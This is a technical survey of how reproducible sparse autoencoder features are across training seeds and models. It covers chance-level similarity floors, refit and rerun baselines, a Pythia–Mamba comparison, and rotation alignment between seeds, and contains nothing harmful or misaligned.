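Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable features often come from regions where several sets of directions serve equally well. A plane is the simplest case. Suppose that part of what a model represents fills a plane, with activations spread evenly in all directions around the origin. Firing strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. One fit learns three directions 120° apart:

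$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Another learns the same arrangement turned by 60°:

$$b_1 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad b_2 = (-1, 0), \quad b_3 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Either set can build any point in the plane from at most two features. The point (1, 0) is $a_1$ alone in the first fit and $b_1 + b_3$ in the second, while $b_1$ is $a_1 + a_2$ in the first. Because the activations are spread evenly, rotating the whole SAE by 60° leaves its loss unchanged, and the starting weights determine which set a fit ends up with.

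The closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero even though both sets span the same plane. A dictionary from another model whose features lie in a perpendicular plane would also have a match rate of zero, so the match rate can't distinguish the refit from the other model. Projecting each set of directions onto the plane the two fits share separates them, because the refit's directions keep their full length and the other model's shrink to zero.

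Researchers have considered this possibility since at least 2015, when Li and colleagues looked for groups of units that span similar low-dimensional spaces in different image networks. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a reason to expect it in SAEs. They argue that many concepts vary continuously along curved surfaces in activation space. An SAE can represent such a surface with a small group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover one patch, and in neither case is the set of directions unique.

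### Evidence from GPT-2

If unstable features share a region of activation space, they should spread over fewer dimensions than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. They put the decoder vectors of a group into a matrix, computed its singular values and divided each by their sum to get shares $q_k$. The effective rank is then

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\right)$$

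which equals the number of dimensions if the vectors spread evenly over them and is smaller if they crowd into a few. In groups of equal size, it was about 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and 81% for stable ones, or roughly 500 against 620.

They then tested whether the region is the same from one fit to the next. They took the $r$ main directions of the unstable features in SAE $a$ and measured how much of the unstable features in SAE $s$ lies within them:

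$$\mathrm{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

Here the columns of $X_s$ are the decoder vectors of the unstable features in $s$, and $P_a$ projects them onto the $r$ directions from $a$. The directions from another SAE captured nearly as much of these vectors as the SAE's own main directions did. In a second test, a classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost as well on another.

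This evidence is weaker than the comparison to a plane suggests. Five hundred dimensions are most of the space, so a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture 65% of a vector's squared length on average. Agreement between seeds is evidence of similarity only when it exceeds 65%. All the SAEs also learned from the same activations, which vary more in some directions than in others, and this alone could make their subspaces similar.

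### A synthetic test of the mechanism

Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 deliberately confined to one shared plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds. The 80 unrelated features recurred almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and the SAEs recovered their true directions less well. But the subspaces that different SAEs learned for this group were clearly more alike than random ones. The researchers found the same split between the two groups when they varied the dimension of the shared space and the number of active features.

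The SAEs probably differ in more than their axes within the plane. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so four evenly spaced features in one SAE would match every direction in the plane. A rate of 0.25 therefore suggests that the SAEs have few features in the plane, or that those features also point partly outside it.

The experiment shows that a shared low-dimensional region is enough to produce unstable features. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

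### An SAE built from pooled features

If the stable features carry most of the useful information, collecting them from several fits should produce a more reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs and dropped any feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They estimated how often each remaining feature recurs, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that recur most often, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

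The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and with a modest number of source SAEs, most of its features were stable. An SAE built from the least frequent features did worse than one trained from random weights for the same number of tokens. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on two measures and slightly lower on two others.

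Unstable directions are probably still useful for reconstruction. In one run, every feature chosen for the new SAE had a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more, but the brief training, which rewards good reconstruction, moved some of them to directions that recur less often. Results from ordinary TopK SAEs also suggest this. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 86.2% to 90.2% and the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%.

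A laboratory could use pooled dictionaries to compare P with Q, but it would need a second pool for P, built from new seeds, as the refit baseline.

### Same direction, same firing and same effect

Two features with the same direction need not fire together, as Suvorikova and colleagues proved, and they need not have the same effect either. Suvorikova and colleagues define the effect of a feature as the change in the model's output when a researcher removes it. If the output responds linearly to the activations, through a fixed matrix $J$, then the similarity of two effects is

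$$s_{\mathrm{effect}} = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_i,\, J d'_j)$$

where $\rho$ is the firing similarity. Two features that rarely fire together therefore can't have similar effects over a whole text, however close their directions. In a real model $J$ varies with the input, and the formula is only an approximation for small changes.

The second factor compares the directions after the later layers have transformed them, which can change the angle between them. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, decoder vectors that point along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$ have a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers ignore $u$ and respond only to $v$, the two features push the output in opposite directions. Perpendicular decoder vectors can also have identical effects.

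Suvorikova and colleagues also analyse absorption, a known fault of SAEs in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, one fit might have separate features for animals and for dogs, while in another the animal feature does not fire on dogs and the dog feature adds both directions. If the animal direction is twice as strong as the dog direction on dog tokens, the dog features in the two fits have perfectly proportional activations but a decoder cosine of only 0.45. The animal features have identical directions but fire on different tokens. The L1 penalty favours the merged version, which gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 2.24 units for every 3 from the separate features.

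Such disagreements are common in the image models on which Li ran the removal test, though the rates may not carry over to language models. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. In the three settings Li compared, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. But at layer 6 of the image model DINOv2, 512 of the 2,560 matched pairs had both cosines above 0.7, and 208 of those 512 failed. Li also made copies of the SAEs with the encoder rows shuffled and the decoder vectors unchanged. Every feature then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

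A matched feature may not fire when the known feature is present on its own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares SAE features with 22 known features. In a poorly trained SAE, one match with a cosine of 0.92 never fired in this test, so removing it changed nothing. Two matches in a well-trained SAE failed in the same way despite cosines above 0.9999.

One of Li's results seems at first to count against the subspace explanation. If two fits share a region and only divide it differently, several features of the second SAE might together reproduce one feature of the first. But when Li fitted the best weighted combination of all the second SAE's features to each feature of the first, only 41 to 62 more pairs out of 2,560 passed in each setting, and almost none of the low-cosine pairs passed.

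The plane example shows how both findings can hold. On the input $a_1$, the second fit uses $b_1$ and $b_3$, so a combination that reproduces $a_1$ must give each a weight of 1. On the input $a_2$, the feature $a_1$ is inactive, but the second fit represents $a_2$ as $b_1 + b_2$. The combination then adds $b_1$ where it should add nothing, and no weight on $b_2$ can cancel it. Two fits can therefore span the same plane even though no fixed combination of features from one reproduces a feature of the other. An intervention on one feature may not carry over to another fit, even when their subspaces agree.

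### The baseline depends on the statistic

Each of these measures has its own refit baseline, and a difference between models can be clear on one measure but indistinguishable from refit variation on another. In the laboratory example, P and Q matched on 40% of features and two fits to P on 42%. Suppose that Q is a fine-tuned copy of P and that the two still share a coordinate system. The laboratory takes the main directions of the unmatched features in P's first dictionary. These capture 80% of the unmatched features in P's second dictionary, by squared length, but only 50% of those in Q's. The gap is therefore 2 points when the laboratory counts matched features and 30 points when it compares subspaces. If the 30-point gap is also large compared with its variation across further refits, the laboratory has found a difference between the models that it could not detect by counting matches.

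The subspace comparison cannot detect when P and Q use the same plane for different concepts, because their subspaces still agree perfectly. Like the decoder cosine, it also needs a common activation space.

*PhysSAE* (2026) studied neural networks that solve physics equations. The average cosine between matched features was only about 0.35 across SAE seeds, but a score for how localised the features' causal effects are stayed stable across retrained networks. This is not a controlled comparison, because the first result varies the SAE seed and the second varies the network seed.

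Giving weak features less weight doesn't necessarily remove the noise. Suvorikova and colleagues compared whole dictionaries using a distance that weights each feature by its energy, which is its average squared firing strength. They tested GPT-2, Pythia 160M and a small model trained on children's stories, with two dictionary sizes and five seeds each. The weakest features, which together held about 10% of the energy, still accounted for 28% to 40% of the distance between fits. The strongest features, which held half of the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%. An unweighted count gives weak features even more influence because it treats every feature equally.

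A laboratory could instead keep counting features but include only those that recur across refits, in line with Gerasimov and colleagues' suggestion to use stability as a filter. In their main setting, this would raise the refit baseline from about 75% to at least 95%. If only 80% of P's stable features then had a counterpart in Q, refitting could explain at most about 5 of the missing 20 percentage points. The filter requires many refits of P and misses any real differences in the unstable features.

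The score expected by chance also depends on the statistic, as the 65% for a random 500-dimensional subspace shows. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries scored the same way. With limited training, the similarity of decoder vectors across seeds could remain within 1.5% of the chance level even when reconstruction appeared to have converged.

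## What random dictionaries would score

If two dictionaries consist of unrelated random directions, the average cosine between a feature in one and its best match in the other is still above zero. It can reach 0.3 in a space with few dimensions. The average similarity between two learned dictionaries is evidence that they found something in common only if it exceeds the average for random directions.

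### Why the best match is above zero

The cosine between a feature direction $u$ and a random unit vector $v$ in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Rotating the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis makes the cosine equal to $v$'s first coordinate. The squares of $v$'s coordinates add up to 1 and all coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. In 128 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.088, so a single random pair is usually close to perpendicular.

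Matching compares $u$ with all $m$ features of the other dictionary and keeps the highest cosine. When $d$ is large, the cosine roughly follows a normal distribution, and the chance that one candidate lies more than $t$ standard deviations above zero is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. About $m e^{-t^2/2}$ of the candidates should do so. The highest cosine lies near the point where this number falls to 1, which is at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln m}$. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

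$$\max_j \cos(u, v_j) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

For 512 features in 128 dimensions, this is $\sqrt{2 \times 6.24 / 128} \approx 0.31$. For 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, about the size of the dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B, it is $\sqrt{2 \times 11.78 / 4096} \approx 0.08$.

The formula gives slightly high values because $e^{-t^2/2}$ overstates the chance of a large cosine. A footnote in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* gives a more exact method. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one random cosine is at most $x$, the largest of $m$ independent ones is at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^m$. The last column below gives the mean of that distribution.

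| Coordinates | Features | Square-root formula | Average best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The score of random dictionaries depends much more on the number of coordinates than on the number of features. Sixteen times as many features raise the score from 0.27 to 0.33, while four times as many coordinates cut it roughly in half.

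The matching rule also affects the floor. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the cosine, so two features that point in opposite directions count as similar. This doubles the number of chances to find a close match and raises the formula's value for 512 features in 128 dimensions from 0.31 to 0.33. One-to-one matching lowers the floor slightly, because some features cannot be paired with their closest match.

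Random dictionaries would score practically zero on a match rate with a cosine threshold of 0.7. For random directions, a cosine of 0.7 is almost eight standard deviations above the mean in 128 dimensions, and 45 in 4,096 dimensions. Random directions would therefore produce none of the matches behind Paulo and Belrose's 30%. Chance similarity matters mainly for averages, such as Song and colleagues' consistency score of 0.80. Random dictionaries would score about 0.14 on that measure.

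### Unmatched features score like random vectors

Researchers noticed the floor in some of the earliest work on SAEs. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* describes dictionaries of several sizes fitted to one 128-dimensional MLP layer of a small language model. The best-match cosines between dictionaries had two peaks, one near 1 and one between about 0.25 and 0.4, where best matches between random directions would also fall.

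*[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* tests this resemblance on the same SAEs. It selects the features in a 1,024-feature dictionary that have a cosine below 0.5 with their best match among 8,192 features, and compares their scores with those of random dictionaries of the same sizes. The two histograms were almost identical. The distance between them was at most about twice the distance between two sets of random scores, and it was smaller than the shift caused by doubling the number of random candidates to 16,384.

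These features are therefore about as close to the larger dictionary as random vectors are. They could be dead features, features that fit noise, or meaningful features missing from the larger dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that many orphans can be explained well, which suggests that at least some of these features are meaningful.

An average cosine is also hard to interpret when the scores have two peaks. If the random floor is 0.3, a dictionary in which half the features recur perfectly and half don't recur at all would average 0.65, and so would one in which every feature has a mediocre match at 0.65. A histogram of the scores distinguishes the two cases.

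### Real activations do not fill the space evenly

The derivation assumes that every direction is equally likely, but an SAE places more of its features where the activations vary most. Two SAEs can therefore resemble each other more than random dictionaries do, even if neither has found a meaningful feature.

For 32,768 random features spread over 768 dimensions, the average best match is about 0.15. Confining the features to the same 100 dimensions raises it to about 0.40. A score of 0.40 could therefore mean that two fits share individual features, or only that their features lie in the same 100 dimensions.

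Li built two stricter controls for the removal test on image models. One used SAEs whose decoder directions stayed frozen at their random starting values while the encoders learned. The other used SAEs trained on artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. These artificial activations have the same uneven spread as the real ones but none of their finer structure. None of the 9,600 pairs that matched an ordinary feature with one from a frozen decoder passed the test, and only one of the 5,120 pairs that matched an ordinary feature with one learned from artificial activations did. Ordinary matched pairs passed 12% to 70% of the time, so the uneven spread alone can't explain those matches.

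However, Li compared the pairs' effects on the model's output, and their cosines could still be well above the random floor. A researcher could measure how much the uneven spread raises agreement between refits by fitting two surrogate SAEs with different seeds and matching them to each other.

Firing correlations need a separate chance baseline. If a million tokens were independent and firing strengths were well behaved, the same argument would give a best correlation of only about 0.005 among 32,768 unrelated features. But features fire rarely and in bursts, and neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Even after Yeung's one-token shift, the correlations stayed at 0.15 or higher.

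*PhysSAE* has a similar difficulty in its test of whether features track physical quantities such as the gradient of a solution. It shuffles each quantity's values across the grid 500 times and takes the highest correlation among all 512 features each time. Taking the highest accounts for the number of candidates, but shuffling destroys the smoothness of the quantities. Two unrelated smooth curves can correlate strongly, so the resulting floor is probably too low. Shifting the values while keeping their order would preserve the smoothness.

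### Reconstruction converges before the features agree

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured how agreement develops during training. Liu derived the average best-match cosine that random dictionaries would score from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines. The predictions were within 0.03% of measured baselines in spaces of 128 to 1,024 dimensions. The first model was a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations.

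The SAEs' reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Over the same period, the decoder vectors of different seeds agreed no better than random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, agreement then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the score of random dictionaries. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction error stopped improving would have concluded that the features were not reproducible.

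In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, agreement at this stage could stay within 1.5% of the floor. If the floor were 0.30, the score would be at most about 0.305. Longer training raised agreement between decoder vectors, but agreement in firing and in function lagged behind.

The abstract also appears word for word under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*. Liu's paper has the same central finding and a similar method, so all three may describe one project. It is safer to count them as one result than as three independent confirmations.

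Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B separately support the same order of events. But after 5 million tokens, their average decoder cosine was already about five times what random dictionaries of that size would score. The runs probably shared a starting point, which may explain the high value.

Reconstruction can converge before the features agree across seeds because the loss depends only on the sum of the active features, and many sets of directions can produce nearly the same sum. Two of Li's frozen decoders with different seeds would score at the floor by construction, yet these decoders left only 11% to 19% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5% to 11% for ordinary SAEs, though they needed two to five times as many active features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, two fits end up with the same features if training gets close to the best possible loss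 and every solution with that loss has the same features. Low reconstruction error doesn't show that either condition holds.

### The Pythia results and a false peak

Liu also tested three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At layer 21 of the largest, dictionary sizes ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions the activations spread over. With enough training, stability reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the floor at every dictionary size. It had seemed to depend on whether the ratio of dictionary size to effective rank crossed a threshold, but that pattern appeared only when the dictionaries were trained for less time.

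These multiples are much higher than the 2.44 on the arithmetic model, but mostly because the floor is lower. Pythia 410M has 1,024-dimensional activations, so the largest dictionary had at most about 10,000 features and a floor of about 0.12. Even 4.7 times that floor is below 0.6, which is less than the 0.73 on the arithmetic model. The arithmetic model's floor was about 0.30, so two identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3 times the floor. Multiples of the floor are therefore useful for comparing fits in the same space, but not for ranking models of different widths.

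Liu also found a case in which agreement far above the floor was misleading. Some training methods restart features that have stopped firing, a step called dead-neuron resampling. With resampling, agreement on the arithmetic model jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level reached without it. A researcher who measured only at epoch 10 would have reported excellent reproducibility. Liu attributes the peak to training dynamics, not learned structure. One possible cause is that resampling often points restarted features at inputs the SAE reconstructs badly, and these may be the same inputs for two SAEs trained on the same data.

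### The chance floor and the refit baseline

A score above the floor shows that two dictionaries have something in common, which could be features, a region of activation space or an effect of training. It doesn't show whether the two models differ. Suppose Q is a fine-tuned copy of P that still shares its coordinate system, and the laboratory fits dictionaries of 16,384 features to their 768-dimensional activations. The floor is then about 0.14. Three invented sets of average cosines show how the conclusion depends on the refits:

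| Two fits to P | P and Q | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | No detectable difference between the models |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | A difference, if refits of P vary little |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | No conclusion possible |

In the first two rows, P and Q score far above the floor, and only the refits show a difference in the second. In the third row, the expected score would be the same whether Q was identical to P or had nothing in common with it. Running more seeds would only make the estimate of that score more precise.

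The SAEs in *PhysSAE* are close to the third row. They have 512 features in 128 dimensions, so the formula gives a floor of 0.31, and the more exact average is 0.27. The average cosine between seeds was about 0.35. If the laboratory used this score to compare one of the physics networks before and after further training, the results for any amount of change, from none to complete, would have to fall between about 0.27 and 0.35. The low agreement is unsurprising because between 77 and 141 features were active on a typical input, which is barely sparse in 128 dimensions.

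If refits with different seeds agree no better than random dictionaries would, the activations may still have a stable set of features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 768-dimensional activations from known dictionaries of different sizes. With 3,072 true features, a TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288, the average was 0.18, close to the 0.16 the formula gives for random dictionaries, although the SAE explained 40% of the variance. Across their experiments, SAEs that recovered the true features poorly also agreed poorly between seeds.

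Choi and colleagues then replaced the encoder with a procedure that optimizes the firing strengths for each input separately before each dictionary update. This method recovered the true features almost perfectly at every size they tested, so the features were recoverable. A laboratory whose refits score no better than random dictionaries should change its training method or train for longer, then measure the refits again before comparing models.

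## Pythia against Mamba, with two seed comparisons as reference

In their comparison of Pythia with Mamba, Wang and colleagues measured a refit baseline for fitting noise and a rerun baseline for ordinary variation between training runs. After accounting for both, only a small difference between the two models remains, and several aspects of the study's design make it hard to attribute that difference to architecture.

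### Three comparisons with one measure

Pythia 160M is a 12-layer transformer that uses attention to draw directly on earlier tokens. Mamba 130M has 24 layers and no attention, and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the Pile and have 768-dimensional residual streams.

Wang and colleagues fitted a ReLU SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models. They matched each of Pythia's 294,912 features to the feature in any Mamba layer whose firing correlated most with it, then averaged these highest correlations to get a similarity score. They ran the same search on a second set of SAEs for the refit baseline, and on another Pythia trained with new starting weights and a new data order for the rerun baseline.

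The first version of the paper, from October 2024, used text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 0.81 for the second set of SAEs, 0.76 for the other Pythia and 0.74 for Mamba. Mamba's score is 0.26 short of a perfect 1. The second set of SAEs falls 0.19 short with no change of model, training Pythia again adds 0.05, and switching to Mamba adds 0.02. On this reading, nearly three quarters of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba comes from fitting the SAEs, and less than a tenth from architecture.

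All three scores are far above chance. The published version compares them with random SAEs that have as many features as Mamba's and the same sparsity. Across 16 repetitions, the average best correlation varied so little that Wang and colleagues put the probability of exceeding 0.196 below 1%. Individual neurons did much worse than SAE features, with an average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba of 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline.

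### The gap changes with the settings

For the published version, Wang and colleagues switched their main experiment to SlimPajama, a broader mix of text, and the gap between the other Pythia and Mamba more than doubled, from 0.02 to 0.044. They also varied the SAEs and the size of the models:

| Setting | Second SAEs, same Pythia | Another Pythia | Mamba | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
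| OpenWebText | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| SlimPajama (main setting) | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.044 |
| Computer code | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 | 0.037 |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.800 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.044 |
| Twice the sparsity penalty | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.046 |
| Twice as many features | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 | 0.055 |

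The three scores fall in the same order in every row, and refitting alone accounts for 59% to 77% of Mamba's shortfall. The original gap of 0.02 is the smallest of the eight, so it is a poor summary of the effect of architecture.

The refit score on computer code may not be a separate measurement, because it equals the SlimPajama score to three decimals although the other two scores rose by about 0.06. In the last row, the other Pythia is v0, an earlier release of the 2.8B model that may differ from the later one in more than its seed. If so, the rerun baseline in that row is too low and the gap too small.

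### Differences between averages don't add up to causes

Correlations don't generally fall by fixed amounts, so the steps from 1 to 0.806, 0.725 and 0.681 don't necessarily measure the separate effects of refitting, retraining and changing the architecture. If fitting noise and a change of model disturb a feature's firing independently, their effects multiply. Retraining Pythia would then multiply the correlation by 0.90 (0.725/0.806), and using Mamba instead would multiply it by 0.84 (0.681/0.806). With perfectly reproducible SAEs, the gap between the two would be about 0.055 instead of 0.044.

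Averages can also hide part of an effect, because the score of a feature that already fails to recur in a refit can't fall much further. Suppose half of a model's features recur perfectly in a refit, with a correlation of 1, and the other half have only chance matches at 0.2, so the refit average is 0.6. If a second model lacks half of the features in each group, the average for the reproducible group falls from 1 to 0.6, but the other group stays at 0.2. The overall average therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which is only half the drop among the reproducible features.

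The last step also reflects differences other than architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and about 30 million fewer parameters, and a different group trained it. The rerun baseline changes only the seed and keeps Pythia's recipe, so the gap includes any effect of Mamba's different recipe.

### One rerun gives no error bar

Wang and colleagues repeated only the random baseline. The refit baseline uses one extra set of SAEs and the rerun baseline one extra Pythia, so the results don't show how much either score would change with another seed. Mamba's 0.681 would be clearly lower if further Pythia runs scored between 0.72 and 0.73, but it would be within the range of Pythia runs if they were spread between 0.67 and 0.78.

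For a claim about reruns, the sample size is one, because all 294,912 correlations in the rerun baseline depend on the same second Pythia. If that run happened to be unusually similar to the first, the whole average would be too high. Treating the features as independent measurements would ignore this and give the gap a standard error of about 0.0002, which would make even a gap of 0.02 look overwhelming.

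Most of the eight settings in the table reuse the same models, so they can't replace repeats either. They show that the ordering holds when the text and the SAEs change, but not that it would hold with another Pythia model.

### The direction of the search matters

When Wang and colleagues searched in the opposite direction, the order of the two models reversed, which, taken at face value, means that Mamba resembles Pythia more than a second Pythia does. Mamba's features had an average best correlation of 0.74 with Pythia's, and the second Pythia's features averaged 0.71.

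The mix of features in each average probably explains this. Features in early layers tend to be simpler and easier to match, and Mamba has proportionally more of these layers. Both averages cover the same Pythia features in the original direction, but in the reverse direction one covers Mamba's features and the other covers the second Pythia's, so the comparison is less fair. The reversal still shows how sensitive the average is, since it raised Mamba's score by about 0.06, more than the 0.044 gap attributed to architecture.

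The comparisons also differ in the number of candidates. The search covers all layers, so each Pythia feature is compared with features from 24 Mamba SAEs, but from at most 12 SAEs of another Pythia. By the square-root formula for random directions, doubling the candidates from 294,912 to 589,824 raises the highest chance similarity by only about 3%, which adds less than 0.01 to a floor of 0.2.

The effect on real matches could be larger. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream contain much of the same information, so several SAEs may recover the same feature. Paulo and Belrose found that a feature had a 42% chance of a counterpart in one other SAE, but about 65% of features had a counterpart in at least one of eight. Mamba's extra layers may therefore raise its score and make the effect of architecture look smaller than it is.

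A fairer search would use every second Mamba layer. This should lose little, because Wang and colleagues found that a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia usually has its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba. The refit baseline's score of 0.806 also comes from a search over a whole model's SAEs, so it isn't comparable with refit scores from a single layer.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with RWKV, a recurrent network that borrows some ideas from transformers. Pythia's features averaged 0.61 in RWKV, but RWKV's features averaged 0.49 in Pythia. The refit baseline covers only Pythia, so the lower score could mean that RWKV represents text differently or that its SAEs are hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues mention SAE training as a possible cause and don't claim that Mamba is closer to Pythia than RWKV is. A second set of SAEs on RWKV would help distinguish these explanations.

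### Simple features match better

Correlation depends on the kind of feature being matched. A feature that fires on one token either fires or doesn't, so two versions of it usually agree closely. Two versions of a feature for a broad theme can differ more in which examples they respond to most strongly. In one pair with a correlation below 0.4, the Pythia feature fires on kinds of intellectual works or parts of them, and the Mamba feature fires on long words related to books, videos and events. They may represent much the same concept but respond most strongly to different examples, or they may represent different concepts.

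To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate the complexity of each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly. Simpler features had higher correlations with both Mamba and the other Pythia. The ratings are rough, however, since GPT-4o's scores explained only 29% of the variance in human scores on a set of 64 features.

The rerun baseline offers a way to correct for complexity. For each Pythia feature $i$, Wang and colleagues subtract its best correlation in the other Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba:

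$$\Delta_i = \rho_i^{\,\text{Pythia}\to\text{Mamba}} - \rho_i^{\,\text{Pythia}\to\text{Pythia}'}$$

If a feature is hard to match because it is complex, both correlations should be low and their difference should be near zero. In the first version of the paper, 90% of the differences lay between −0.22 and 0.14. In the published version, that range was −0.23 to 0.07, and more than 60% of features had a difference between −0.05 and 0.05.

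Showing that a feature is shared between architectures requires a high correlation with Mamba as well as a small difference. Wang and colleagues interpret the features with differences near zero as present in both architectures. But a feature whose best correlation is 0.15 in both Mamba and the other Pythia also has a difference of zero, and it has no good counterpart in either model. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, and random SAEs score at about that level.

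The features with the most negative $\Delta_i$ may be ones that Pythia has and Mamba lacks, but $\Delta_i$ might range this widely even without a change of architecture. With a third Pythia, we could compare each feature's matches in two reruns to measure how widely $\Delta_i$ varies by chance. The subtraction also assumes that complexity lowers both correlations equally. If Mamba expresses broad themes with slightly different preferences, complex features will have negative differences even when the theme is present. Wang and colleagues report that they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

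### Why directions from different seeds need a rotation first

Firing correlation let Wang and colleagues avoid comparing directions, which generally don't correspond between separately trained models, even between two functionally identical Pythia models.

To see why, suppose that a researcher applies the same rotation $R$ to every vector a model writes into its residual stream and to every vector it uses to read from it. Reading takes a dot product, and rotating both vectors leaves it unchanged:

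$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx) = w \cdot x$$

Apart from details of how the model normalizes its activations, every later computation receives the same numbers, so the output stays the same. The training loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't favour any orientation. In two dimensions, a rotation by 90° moves a feature from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine between the two versions is 0 even though they fire on the same tokens with the same strength.

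In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested how much this matters on nine Pythia 70M models with different seeds. McCann applied the SAEs fitted to one model to the activations of the other eight, at seven points in the residual stream. An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average activation. The mean explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across the seven points and was negative in the deeper layers.

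McCann then aligned the models by running the same text through both and finding the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F$$

Each row of $A_0$ and $A_N$ is one token's activation, with the mean subtracted. Finding the orthogonal matrix $R$ that best maps $A_N$ onto $A_0$ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its exact solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_N^\top A_0$. The researcher rotates the new activations with $R$ before passing them to the old SAE, so the SAE doesn't need retraining.

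| Measure, range over seven points in the model | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average firing correlation of a feature with itself across models | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.252 to 0.437 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8.3% | 15.1% to 50.8% |

The rotations were large, with the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix, $\lVert R - I \rVert_F$, averaging 31.99. The square of this distance equals $2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. By this measure, the two models' axes are no more closely aligned than randomly chosen ones.

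Explained variance makes the alignment look more complete than it is. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a control on a much smaller model trained to match brackets. The SAEs reconstructed random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations. Most of the recovery could therefore come from matching the mean and covariance of the activations, without matching their features.

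The firing correlations are a stricter test, and rotation restores them only partly. Even after rotation, at least half of the features at nearly every point had a correlation below 0.5 with themselves in another model. These correlations are much lower than the 0.725 that Wang and colleagues found between two larger Pythias, but the measures differ because McCann applied the same feature to both models, while Wang and colleagues searched a separately fitted set of SAEs for the best match.

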